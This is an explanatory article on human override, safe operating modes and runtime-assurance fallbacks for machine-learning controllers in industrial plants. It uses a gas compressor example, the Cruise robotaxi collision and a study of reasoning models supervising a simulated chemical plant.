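# Human override and safe operating modes in equipment controlled by machine learning

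## From an alert to a machine's response

Human override is a person's power to replace, block or reverse an automatic system's action on equipment. Refineries, pipelines, power stations and factories have relied on it for as long as they have had automatic controls. For most of that time, the controls followed rules written by engineers, and an operator who disagreed with an action could look up the rule behind it. Machine learning has partly changed this, because the software learns its behaviour from data. Some plants use it to spot faults early, others use it to recommend settings, and a few let it set the controls.

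The *operator* is the person responsible for the equipment while it runs, whether beside it or in a control room in another town. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), which dealt with conventional automation, described a growing number of jobs in which people have very high responsibility and very little to do. To override the equipment, such a person has to switch from watching to acting, often at short notice.

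### The layers of control

An electrically driven gas compressor on a pipeline raises the pressure of the gas so that it flows on to the next station. The motor turns a shaft that runs in bearings. The compressor can keep running at full speed, slow down, or stop.

The sensors and actuators are at the bottom. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes them in its 2023 guide to securing operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. Actuators are the valves, breakers, switches and motors that act on the process directly. The compressor has vibration probes and thermometers at its bearings, pressure gauges at its inlet and outlet, and a motor drive that changes the shaft's speed.

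Local controllers are one layer up. Each compares a measurement with a *set point*, the value the measurement should stay at, and computes a command from the difference. If the outlet pressure drops, the controller raises the motor speed until the pressure recovers. According to NIST, each cycle of such a control loop can take from milliseconds to minutes, and people may be unable to keep up with the fast loops reliably. Most control systems also have a manual mode, the oldest form of override, in which a person gives every command.

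Supervisory control collects readings from many local controllers, displays them on the operator's screens, raises alarms and sends the controllers new set points. A single site usually uses a distributed control system for this, while a pipeline uses a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which polls remote stations at intervals. NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples. With a 60-second interval, a remote operator may be seeing compressor readings that are a minute old, although the control server also monitors priority signals from alarm systems in the field.

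A *safety instrumented system* operates alongside these layers, using separate sensors, logic and actuators to shut equipment down at fixed limits, independently of normal control. It is meant to bring the equipment to a *safe state*, in which the hazard is absent or acceptably small. For a compressor with a disintegrating bearing, that means stopping the shaft. The system is separate so that a failure of the normal controls does not also disable the protection. Some newer designs let the two systems exchange information, but NIST notes that the safety system must still meet the same international standard.

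Suppose a healthy bearing on the compressor vibrates at about 2.5 millimetres per second, the control system sounds an alarm at 7, and the safety instrumented system stops the machine at 11. Engineers chose both limits, which stay fixed until an engineer changes them.

### Where machine learning enters

Fault detection is the most modest use. The compressor has a fault detector, a model that engineers trained on past vibration, temperature and load readings. It produces a score for bearing damage, which can rise while the vibration is still at 4 millimetres per second, well below any fixed limit, so operators have more time to respond. At TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, a Honeywell system monitors a delayed coking unit, which breaks heavy oil residue down into lighter products and solid coke. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that the system forecast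 five events, on average 12 minutes before the alarms. These results are preliminary, and they don't show how often the system forecast events that never happened.

A detector on its own does not act on the equipment, so the operator has no action to overrule but must decide whether to believe the detector. An *alert* is any notice the system sends to a person about the state of the equipment. An *alarm* is an alert that requires the operator to act within a limited time. A *nuisance alert* is one that requires no action, whether or not something is wrong. The operator risks losing a bearing by dismissing a true alert and losing production by obeying a nuisance alert.

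Some systems go a step further and recommend what to do. The chemical company Evonik runs models at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium that propose the most efficient plant settings within seconds on a dashboard and leave the final decision to the operator. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use in the distillation of 1-butene, a chemical raw material, fell by an average of 6% after the dashboard was introduced, though other changes at the plant may account for some of the fall. The operator can overrule the software by leaving the settings alone, but needs the time and knowledge to tell good advice from bad. Evonik is also developing a way to transfer the results to the plant's controls automatically. The operator would then have to intervene to reject the advice, even if the model itself stayed the same.

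That would make it a *learned controller*, one that chooses its actions using a model trained on data instead of rules written by an engineer. Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia already has several, in the unit that strips acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa, the supplier, used reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and keeps those that earn a higher score. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes building a simulator of the plant, training and checking the controllers on it, and then connecting them to the existing control system. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports savings of 10–15% in steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and far fewer manual interventions. The savings figures are preliminary, and the project's owner and supplier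 both have an interest in presenting it favorably.

Unlike the other two uses, overruling a learned controller requires something else to control the process once the operator switches the controller off. An older control loop may take over, or the operator may have to run the process by hand. The operator may be out of practice if manual interventions have become rare.

Newer products combine all three uses. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) announces a platform that detects abnormal situations, makes recommendations and acts on the operator's behalf, with a live proof of concept at Borouge International's site in Abu Dhabi. According to the announcement, operators will be able to take on a wider span of responsibility, and less experienced people will be able to run plants. If that happens, the person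 who has to overrule the software will be watching more equipment and may know less about it.

### One alert, followed through

At 02:10, the compressor's fault detector gives a score above the threshold engineers set. Vibration is 4 millimetres per second, which is too low to trigger the fixed alarm.

The software then compares the possible responses. Running at full speed would keep the gas moving but wear the bearing further. The machine could also stop, which would remove the hazard but cut off the supply. The software selects 70% of full speed, which lowers the load on the bearing and still delivers some gas. This is a *degraded mode*, meaning continued operation with reduced speed, load or functions, chosen to lower risk.

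At 02:11 the operator receives a notice with the score, the vibration trend and the proposed response. The operator checks the second vibration probe on the same bearing, then the bearing temperature, and perhaps calls a technician. The detector may lack relevant information. For example, the next station may already be short of a compressor, or a maintenance crew may have worked on that probe the previous afternoon. At 02:15 the operator accepts the slow-down. If the operator had cancelled it or ordered a full stop instead, that command would have been an *override*, which is a human command that replaces, blocks or reverses an automatic action.

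The local controller receives the new speed set point, the motor drive slows the shaft, and the operator checks that the vibration has come down. If the software had instead requested human control at 02:11, the time from that request to the operator's first effective command would have been the *takeover time*. It includes noticing the message, understanding it and reaching the right control, so it is always longer than the time needed to press a button.

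At 02:11 nobody could have known whether the cause was a worn bearing or a loose probe. A technician opens the machine the next day to find out. If the bearing is worn, the crew replaces it, and someone has to decide when the compressor may return to full speed and under which controls. If the probe was loose, the notice was a nuisance alert.

### Four grades of authority

In that account, the software waited for an answer, but the plant's owner could have given it more or less authority. Most arrangements fit one of four levels of authority.

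| Grade | What the software does about the bearing | If nobody answers | How the operator overrules it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Displays "slow to 70%" | Full speed continues | Ignores the advice or does something else |
| Act on consent | Prepares the command and waits for approval | Full speed continues | Refuses consent |
| Act unless vetoed | Announces the slow-down and starts a countdown | The compressor slows when the countdown ends | Cancels before the countdown ends |
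| Act and inform | Slows the compressor and sends a notice | The compressor has already slowed | Reverses the action |

The countdown is the *veto window*, the time between announcing an automatic action and carrying it out, during which a person can cancel it. Under "act on consent", a damaged bearing keeps running at full speed if the operator is busy elsewhere or the communication link has failed. Under "act unless vetoed", the compressor slows down in the same situation, which is welcome if the bearing is failing but expensive if the probe is loose. The choice therefore depends on which mistake would be worse, and a plant may well choose differently for different actions on the same machine. For example, it could allow the slow-down unless someone vetoes it but require consent for a full stop.

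The idea of grading machine authority predates these products. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and became the source of a widely used ten-level scale. The scale runs from a human doing everything to a computer acting and disregarding the human, and the four grades above match four consecutive levels in the middle. Critics later found a single scale too coarse and preferred to grade four stages of the work separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The compressor is an example of why, since its detector gathers and analyses readings without human help, but a person must choose the response.

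### What learning changes

A learned model's alarms can be harder to explain and predict than those triggered by a fixed limit. If the limit is a vibration of 7 millimetres per second, anyone can read the number, see why the alarm sounded and work out when it will sound again. Older automation with fixed limits also fails, and 7 millimetres per second may be a poor choice.

A machine-learning model can go wrong outside its training data. Evonik says that historical operating data in its industry capture only a fraction of the states a plant can be in, and that some situations have never occurred. Its engineers therefore checked a simulation against real operating data, used it to simulate more than a million operating scenarios, and trained their models on those. This widens the coverage, but only to conditions that the simulation represents properly. Engineer Live reports that the Fadhili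 controllers adapt to scenarios their training did not explicitly include, but Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* gives Yokogawa's own definition, under which such a controller copes with new situations "to a certain extent". Operators need to know that limit to decide whether to step in.

One remedy is a *fallback controller*, a simpler, better-understood controller that takes over from the learned one. It works only if it takes over while the equipment is in the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the equipment within its limits. For example, a gas compressor surges (the flow through it briefly reverses) when the flow drops too low for the pressure it is working against. A simple controller can prevent this by opening a recycle valve, but even one with sound rules must take over before the flow collapses.

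Learned models also drift. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes drift as a loss of accuracy when new data no longer resemble the training data. If a crew fits the compressor with a new type of bearing that hums at a slightly different frequency, the detector's scores shift, although nobody has changed the software and the screen looks the same.

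The operator also often cannot tell why the model produced a given score. A score of 0.83 for bearing damage does not show whether it came from the vibration, the temperature or some combination of readings that no engineer would have thought to check. The operator in the example checked the second probe and the thermometer because their readings did not depend on the model.

### Who overrules whom

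So far, "override" has meant a person overruling a machine. People also use the word when a protective system in the same plant overrules a person.

Engineers who control particle accelerators discussed how to keep opaque models from making risky decisions with expensive hardware after a physicist raised the question on the mailing list for EPICS, a widely used set of control software. Pete Jemian of Argonne National Laboratory answered that operating a machine and safeguarding it are separate matters, and that the safeguards should be built first and the machine operated within them. Joshua Einstein-Curtis advised against giving a controller even the ability to output something damaging. Henderson (2023), in *Safely proceeding machine learning applications*, added that a human should almost always start a process that a learned model runs, that a person should always oversee it, and that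 the model should have access only to the controls its task needs. He also wanted the model to display a live estimate of its own uncertainty. These are practitioners' opinions, untested by any trial, but the Fadhili project followed the same order. According to Engineer Live, the plant kept its existing safety and interlock functions (logic that blocks an action unless certain conditions hold) when the learned controllers were added.

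On the compressor, the operator may cancel the slow-down at 4 millimetres per second, and may be right to do so. At 11 millimetres per second, the safety instrumented system stops the shaft, and neither the operator nor the learned model can override it. Preventing this shutdown requires a *bypass*, the deliberate, usually temporary, disabling of a protective function, for instance while a technician tests a probe. A bypass and a veto may both appear as buttons on a screen, but a veto returns a decision to the operator with the protection still in place. If a bearing starts to fail while the shutdown is bypassed, only the ordinary controls and the operator's attention are left to stop the machine.

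## Safe operating modes and the choice between them

The compressor's safety instrumented system can only stop the shaft, which it does when vibration reaches 11 millimetres per second. Below that limit, the operator and the software can choose among several modes. Engineers need to list these modes before the machine goes into service, because an improvised response will not have been tested.

### From reduced load to no power

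A list for the compressor might have four entries:

- run at 70% of full speed;
- run at the lowest stable speed with the recycle valve open, so that gas circulates inside the station and none reaches the pipeline;
- ramp down to a standstill under control;
- cut the power to the motor and let the shaft coast.

The modes on the list differ in how much gas they deliver and in what equipment must still work. The first three need a working motor drive. Recycling also needs a valve that opens and a cooler, because gas heats up each time it passes through a compressor. Cutting the power is last because it needs only a breaker, so it can still be used when almost everything else has failed.

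Chemical plants have similar lists of safe modes. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) let the software controlling a simulated plant cut production by 25% or 50% in stages, lower the pressure by a step, "park" the plant at its minimum stable rate, or shut it down in an orderly way. Automatic interlocks, which stop the plant at fixed limits, remained in place as a backstop whichever option the software chose.

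For robots that share a space with people, the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes a shorter series of steps. The robot slows when a worker enters an outer zone and stops before the worker can reach the hazard. OSHA adds that where safety depends on a reduced speed, a separate safety function should check that the machine keeps to it. The compressor needs the same check, because a command to slow to 70% protects the bearing only if the shaft slows down, and a faulty drive might fail to respond.

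### The three stop categories

Stopping can itself mean several things. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarizes:

- **Category 0** cuts the power to the actuators immediately. The stop is uncontrolled.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the controls bring the machine to rest, then cuts it.
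- **Category 2** brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may swing off its programmed path, whereas in a category 1 stop it stays on the path. The company uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or when the safety-related part of the control system has a fault. After such a fault, the controls needed to guide a gentler stop may be unreliable.

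Category 2 suits short interruptions. OSHA describes a robot that stands still under power while a worker is nearby and resumes by itself once the worker has left, which saves time and wear on the switchgear. If sensors detect any movement during the standstill, they trigger an immediate stop.

An emergency stop must not leave the power on in this way. According to a manual from the motor maker JVL, which cites the standard, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine, and must override all other functions in all modes.

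In a category 0 stop, the breaker opens and the compressor's heavy shaft coasts to a standstill. The bearings need oil until the shaft stops, so the oil pump must have its own power supply. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of a machine's zone of operation while it coasts. A category 1 stop is better for the compressor as long as the drive and the controller both work, because the drive can slow the shaft while the controller opens the recycle valve to prevent surge.

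### When stopping adds a hazard

All three categories assume that a stopped machine is safe, which is not true of some equipment. A legged robot uses its motors to stay upright, so if someone cuts the power, it falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button. A crane relies on its brake to hold a load. If power is cut, the load stays hanging if a spring closes the brake and electric power holds it open, but it drops if the brake needs power to grip.

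Shutting off all the equipment on a chemical reactor can be dangerous. An exothermic reaction gives off heat, and the material already in the vessel keeps reacting after the feed valves close. If the shutdown also stops the cooling pumps, the temperature rises, which speeds up the reaction and releases more heat. The safe state therefore includes a running pump, and an engineer who lists "stop" as a safe mode has to specify which equipment must keep running.

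Alhazmi contrasts chemical plants with driverless metro lines, which can fall back on stopping the train. Shutting down a chemical plant interrupts production, and process-safety incidents concentrate in the shutdown and start-up phases. Robots that handle objects have a milder version of the problem. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a failed action can leave a robot unable to continue its original plan, so that it needs a recovery procedure, a safe way to end the task, or help.

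### The minimal risk condition and the Cruise collision

In automated driving, the fallback is called a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that a vehicle enters when it cannot or should not continue its trip. Under SAE J3016, the industry's standard classification of driving automation, high automation starts at the level where the vehicle can reach this state without a human driver. Some risk remains, since a car stopped in a traffic lane could still be hit from behind.

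The robotaxi company Cruise published its own ladder of five degraded states in a safety report in November 2022. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reproduced it in a technical analysis that Cruise (2024) released as part of an investigation report after a collision. In the first state, a car with a harmless malfunction finished its shift. In the second, it completed the current trip under stricter driving limits and returned to the depot. In the third, it pulled over at the side of the road. In the fourth, a backup system slowed the car gradually while steering it clear of places such as intersections. In the fifth, the main driving system had failed completely and the car stopped quickly in its lane.

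A separate protocol selected the response to a collision, and on 2 October 2023 it selected a poor one. At about 9:29 p.m., a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing 5th Street in San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The car started braking a quarter of a second before it struck her at 18.6 miles per hour (30 km/h). Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the collision only by braking from the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact, and concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

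The car's software then chose on its own how to stop, based on its estimate of which side of the car had taken the impact. Just before contact, the lidar sensors (which measure distance with laser light) could detect only the woman's raised leg, which stuck out towards the adjacent lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The prescribed response to a side impact was to stop in the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop.

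The car came to rest 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman and moved off again less than a tenth of a second later. It was already in the outermost lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on the map, so the software drove on to find a better place to stop. The car reached 7.7 miles per hour (12 km/h) and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). It came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact because one rear wheel was no longer turning in step with the others, which put the car into a degraded state that required an immediate stop.

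Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Cruise had hired the firm and supplied its data, and much of the detail about the collision protocol is blacked out in the published version, so outsiders cannot check all of the reasoning. The finding about the second movement is still unfavourable to Cruise. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

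Cruise also had remote staff who could watch the car. According to notes from the company's internal review, one of them remembered seeing and hearing the impact, and another remembered that the car was already pulling over. The outside investigators could not question either of them. Even if both accounts are accurate, the car moved off less than two seconds after the impact, too soon for anyone to realistically take over, so the software had to choose the right mode without human help.

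Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side impact in traffic, but a terrible one if somebody is under the car. The software had poor evidence about where the woman was, yet it chose to pull over, which was right only if its estimate of her position was correct. A better rule would have taken into account how bad each manoeuvre would be if the estimate were wrong.

### Choosing by probability and cost

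The same question about the compressor can be worked through with invented figures. Suppose that a bearing failure at full speed costs 1,000,000 in repairs and lost supply. Slowing to 70% costs 5,000 in lost deliveries and removes 90% of the risk. Stopping costs 40,000 and removes all of it. Let *p* be the probability that the bearing will fail at full speed before a technician can open the machine the next day. The expected cost of each mode is then:

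- full speed: 1,000,000 × *p*
- slow to 70%: 5,000 + 100,000 × *p*
- stop: 40,000

Slowing is cheaper than running at full speed when 1,000,000*p* exceeds 5,000 + 100,000*p*, or when *p* is above 5,000 ÷ 900,000, about 0.56%. Stopping is cheaper than slowing when 5,000 + 100,000*p* exceeds 40,000, or when *p* is above 35%.

| Probability of failure | Full speed | Slow to 70% | Stop | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
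| 0.2% | 2,000 | 5,200 | 40,000 | Full speed |
| 4% | 40,000 | 9,000 | 40,000 | Slow |
| 20% | 200,000 | 25,000 | 40,000 | Slow |
| 50% | 500,000 | 55,000 | 40,000 | Stop |

The lower threshold is low because a slow-down costs far less than a wrecked compressor. The operator should therefore slow the machine even though the bearing will almost certainly survive the night. More than 99 in 100 slow-downs made right at that threshold will prove unnecessary, so operators who see only the outcomes may well conclude that the detector is useless.

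The degraded mode also raises the probability of failure at which the compressor should stop. If it could only run at full speed or stop, stopping would be the better choice from 4% upwards. With the 70% mode available, it can keep delivering gas up to a probability of 35%. This depends heavily on the claim that slowing removes 90% of the risk, which is probably the figure the engineers know least about, since few owners let damaged bearings run at reduced speed to find out. If slowing removes only half of the risk, slowing becomes the better choice at 1% and stopping at 7%, so a compressor with a 20% probability of failure should stop.

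The calculation leaves out any risks at restart, which would raise the cost of a stop above 40,000. It also covers only money. If a disintegrating bearing could injure someone, the owner can't simply add the injury to the repair bill. This is one reason the fixed shutdown at 11 millimetres per second stays in place regardless of the result.

The choice is also less final than it looks in the table. An operator who slows the machine at 02:15 can check the second probe afterwards and return to full speed if the first one was loose. Slowing early gives the operator time to find out more, with a moderate loss of output. For the same reason, a full stop deserves more checking beforehand, as long as the machine is already running slowly during the checks.

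### When the score is not a probability

The thresholds apply to the true probability of failure, but the detector outputs only a score. A detector is *well calibrated* if about 5% of the cases it scores at 5% fail, and likewise for other scores. Many models are not well calibrated, even when they correctly rank damaged bearings as more likely to fail than healthy ones.

One common cause is the training data. Faults are rare, so engineers often add examples of them until half of the training set consists of damaged bearings. Suppose that only 1% of the bearings the detector examines in service are about to fail. A score of 0.83 corresponds to odds of about 4.9 to 1 in the training set. The odds in service are 99 times lower, about 0.05 to 1, because healthy bearings outnumber damaged ones by 99 to 1 instead of being equally common. The probability is therefore roughly 4.7%. The compressor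 should slow down, but software that treated the score as an 83% probability would stop it.

The correct thresholds on this detector's scale are 0.36 for slowing and 0.98 for stopping. If the software applied the 35% threshold directly to the score, it would stop the machine at a true probability of 0.54%, where running at full speed is still narrowly the cheapest choice. The owner would pay 40,000 to avoid an expected loss of about 5,400.

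An error in the other direction costs more per case. If a detector reports a tenth of the true probability, a bearing with a 5% chance of failing gets a score of 0.5%, just under the threshold. The compressor then stays at full speed at an expected cost of 50,000, when slowing it would have cost 10,000. This detector can never recommend a stop, since even a bearing that is certain to fail scores only 10%. Drift can produce either error in a detector that was well calibrated when the plant installed it.

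Engineers can correct such errors by comparing past scores with what technicians found when they opened the machines. This takes a lot of data for scores near 0.56%. Even 600 cases in a row without a failure would barely establish, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 0.5%. The owner of a handful of compressors will never collect that many, so the lower threshold must be based on data pooled from many sites or on an engineer's judgment. The upper threshold is easier to check, because a few dozen cases are enough to tell 35% from 5%.

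### What a suggestion should contain

If the software leaves the choice to the operator, or leaves time for a veto, its message has to supply what the calculation needs. Suppose the owner has authorized the software to slow the machine unless someone vetoes it. The notice at 02:11 might then read:

> The drive-end bearing on compressor 2 may be damaged. About 5 in 100 bearings with readings like these fail within a day at full speed. Vibration is 4 mm/s and rising by 0.2 mm/s per hour. At this rate it will reach the alarm limit in 15 hours and the shutdown limit in 35. Slowing to 70% would cost 5,000 and remove most of the risk. Stopping would cost 40,000 and remove all of it. Staying at full speed would cost nothing now but leave the full risk. The second probe's readings have not yet been compared. The compressor will slow to 70% at 02:21 unless you cancel.

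The notice lists all three modes, including the machine's current one. If it offered only the slow-down, an operator who disagreed could refuse but would have to work out an alternative alone. Staying at full speed is listed because it is the baseline for judging the other modes. The software in Alhazmi's study similarly rejected any change of settings that a simulation predicted would trip the plant when keeping the current settings would not.

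Each option comes with its predicted consequences. Alhazmi's system obtained these by running a model of the plant forward under each candidate action, which showed whether the plant would stay within its limits, how long it would take to trip if it did not, and what the product would contain. Such predictions depend on a guess about what is disturbing the plant and on the assumption that the disturbance will not change. An operator who knows about a recent repair, for example, may have good reason to distrust them.

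The notice contains two countdowns, one to the equipment reaching a limit and one to the veto window closing, and software can easily confuse them. Alhazmi's system calculated the first by dividing the remaining margin by the current trend, and reported the value as stable if the trend pointed away from the limit or was smaller than its own statistical error. Without the check against statistical error, a noisy sensor would produce a new and alarming countdown every few minutes. A straight-line forecast can still be too optimistic for a failing bearing, whose vibration may climb faster as the damage spreads. Here the limit is 35 hours away and the veto window lasts ten minutes, so the owner could lengthen the window, but the bearing would then run at full speed for longer.

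Confidence appears as a frequency, "5 in 100", instead of a raw score of 0.83, which this operator would probably read as near certainty. The line about the second probe identifies evidence missing from the estimate and gives the operator something to do during the ten minutes. Experiments with operators are needed to test whether such information leads to better decisions.

The last line covers the case in which nobody answers. At a failure probability of 5%, slowing down is the better default, with an expected cost of 10,000 against 50,000 for continuing at full speed. At 40%, stopping would be best, but the expected cost of slowing down is only 5,000 higher. The software could then slow the machine without consent and wait for consent to stop it, which avoids an unattended shutdown and adds little expected cost if the operator is slow to reply. The timer has to run at the compressor station,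 since a broken link to the control room may be the reason nobody answers.

### A reasoning model as plant supervisor

Alhazmi's paper, published in August 2026, went further and left the choice entirely to software. It tested *large reasoning models*, language models that work through intermediate steps before answering. The models had no special training for the task and received roughly what a control-room operator would have: alarms, trends, margins to each limit, a description of the plant, and the simulation for trying out actions.

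The plant was the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used public simulator based on a real chemical process. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a recycle compressor and a stripper, and becomes unstable without control. Ordinary control loops ran the plant, and the model supervised them. The model could change set points within limits, switch on protective control functions that engineers had prepared, start one of the production cuts or other prepared procedures, do nothing, or order a shutdown. It could not move a valve directly, and a separate program checked every proposal before it took effect.

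Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each, with different measurement noise, for a total of 39 episodes of up to 48 simulated hours. In 15 episodes, the ordinary loops alone let the reactor pressure rise until the interlock tripped the plant. The plant's existing advanced controls, which experts had designed for it, kept it running within its limits in all 39. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5, set to reason at length, did so too, as did DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which cost about 7 US cents per episode. Sonnet-5 with less reasoning did so in 38 episodes, and GLM-5.2 in 37.

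The comparison with the ordinary loops makes the result look stronger than it is. Alhazmi chose the severity of the 15 episodes so that the loops would fail and the advanced controls would succeed, and the models could switch on the parts of the advanced controls that the loops lacked. A simple table of rules, including one that cut production when the pressure became critical, kept the plant within its limits just as well. The reasoning model, Sonnet-5, was better at diagnosis. It named the right cause at some point in all 15 episodes, against 2 for the rule table, although its final diagnoses were less accurate than that count suggests. A correct diagnosis could matter a great deal in a situation for which nobody has prepared a protective function, but the test did not include any such situation.

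The four model configurations supervised 156 episodes, three of which ended in a trip. In one, Sonnet-5 with less reasoning mistook a feed imbalance for a sticking valve. In another, GLM-5.2 intervened in a disturbance that would have corrected itself, and its actions drained a vessel to the trip level. In the third, GLM-5.2 identified the right cause but then abandoned that diagnosis. The checking program allowed every harmful step because it examined actions one at a time, and each looked acceptable by itself. The models also intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that needed no response, though only once with serious consequences.

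The way plant data was presented affected what the models did. In one scenario, the plant was meant to switch to a different product grade, and the summary gave the target and the measured value side by side. Sonnet-5 took no action in any of the three runs, and the product ended up 13.6 percentage points away from its target composition. When Alhazmi added a line stating the difference between the two numbers, the model corrected the grade every time, to within 0.2 points on average. The study did not compare the models with human operators, who might have done the subtraction themselves.

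It also did not test whether the models would shut down a plant that could not be saved. The advanced controls had already shown that every dangerous episode was recoverable without a shutdown, and the scoring counted an orderly shutdown as a failure. No model ordered one in any episode, which was correct in these scenarios.

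## Automatic fallback from a learned controller

The checking program in Alhazmi's study let harmful actions through because it checked each action in isolation. A stricter check lets an action through only if a fallback controller could still return the plant to a safe state afterwards. Engineers call this *runtime assurance* because the check runs while the equipment is operating.

Learned controllers particularly need automatic fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that realistic systems with learned parts can't yet be completely verified, and that tests and proofs made beforehand can't guarantee that such a system will behave only in ways its designers anticipated. Checking at runtime is easier because the check only has to judge the next action.

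### The Simplex architecture

Suppose the compressor's owner installs a learned controller that sets the motor speed and the recycle valve to save electricity. In the *Simplex architecture*, the best-known form of runtime assurance, it works alongside a monitor and a fallback controller. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The learned controller reads the sensors and proposes a speed and a valve position.
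2. The monitor calculates every state the compressor could be in by the next check if it carried out the proposal.
3. If the fallback controller could still keep the compressor within its limits from all of these states, the monitor passes the proposal on to the local controllers.
4. If even one of the states would be beyond rescue, the monitor discards the proposal and puts the fallback controller in charge.

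The usual reference for Simplex is Lui Sha's 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a University of Illinois dissertation, described Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the fallback with two sorting programs, a fast one that can't be verified and a slow one that has been. The fast program may reorder the items in the list but not add, change or delete any. A short verified routine then checks that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

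A command to a machine is harder to check than a sorted list, because nobody may know what the correct command would have been. Sha therefore proposed a monitor that rejects any command that might take the equipment outside the range in which the simple controller can stabilize it, and accepts all others. The learned controller can then issue wasteful or wrong commands, as long as the simple controller can still recover from them.

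Sha's example from practice was the Boeing 777, whose control software was conventional. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while a secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which by 2008 had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft was supposed to stay within the range that the secondary one could handle.

The design works only if the simple controller keeps working when the complex one fails. According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it works correctly under every fault they have assumed. If both controllers share a computer on the compressor, for instance, a learned model that uses up all the processing time could stop the fallback from running.

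### The recoverable-region rule

Researchers in reinforcement learning call a monitor that replaces unsafe actions a *shield*. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule in a form that carries over to the compressor. Let *s* be the present state of the equipment and *a* the proposed action. Let *F*(*s*, *a*) be the set of all states that could follow, and *R* the recoverable region. The equipment then receives:

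- the proposed action *a*, if *F*(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *R*, meaning that every state that could follow lies in *R*;
- the fallback controller's action, otherwise.

Any possible state outside *R*, however improbable, is enough for a rejection. The operator choosing between safe modes, by contrast, weighed the probability of a bearing failure against its cost.

The guarantee requires that every state in *R* be within the equipment's limits, and that from every state in *R* the fallback controller have an action whose possible results all lie in *R*. Suppose the equipment starts inside *R*. If the monitor accepts the learned controller's proposal, the rule keeps the equipment inside *R*, and if the monitor rejects it, the fallback controller's action does. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so the equipment never leaves *R*, whatever the learned controller proposes.

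A major advantage of the proof is that it requires no assumptions about the learned model, but it does require *F* to be complete. If the compressor can reach a state that the engineers left out of *F*, the guarantee does not hold.

*R* is also smaller than the set of permitted states. For example, a compressor can be just under its temperature limit but heating too fast for any controller to keep it below the limit. A weak fallback makes *R* smaller still, so the learned controller can operate only in a narrow range of states. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robot with several fallback controllers. Its software calculates the recoverable region for current conditions and switches between the fallbacks, which lets the learned controller operate over a wider range.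 The researchers report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults.

### A temperature limit worked through

Suppose the gas leaving the compressor must not exceed 150 °C and can heat up by at most 0.5 °C per second. The monitor checks the temperature every 2 seconds. Once the fallback controller takes over, it needs 6 seconds to slow the shaft and stop the temperature from rising.

In those 6 seconds the gas can heat up by 3 °C, so the recoverable region ends at 147 °C. Between two checks it can heat up by another 1 °C. The fallback must therefore take over by

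150 − 0.5 × (2 + 6) = 146 °C.

At 146.5 °C the compressor is still recoverable, but if the monitor left the learned controller running, the gas could reach 147.5 °C by the next check and peak at 150.5 °C.

If the only fallback is a person who needs 60 seconds to give the right command, the delay grows to 68 seconds, and the takeover must begin by 116 °C. The table adds variations, including a remote control room that receives readings once every 60 seconds, as over a slow SCADA link.

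| What takes over | Longest delay | Takeover must begin by |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback controller at the station, checks every 2 s | 8 s | 146 °C |
| Fallback controller at the station, checks every 10 s | 16 s | 142 °C |
| Fallback controller in the control room, readings every 60 s | 66 s | 117 °C |
| Person at the station, checks every 2 s | 68 s | 116 °C |
| Person in the control room, readings every 60 s | 126 s | 87 °C |

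If the gas normally leaves the compressor at 120 °C, the last three rows are useless, because the takeover would have to begin before the machine reached its working temperature. If the owner assumes a slower rise to make the numbers fit, the limit no longer holds in the worst case. A person can still be a good backup for slow faults. At 0.05 °C per second, the gas takes ten minutes to go from 120 to 150 °C.

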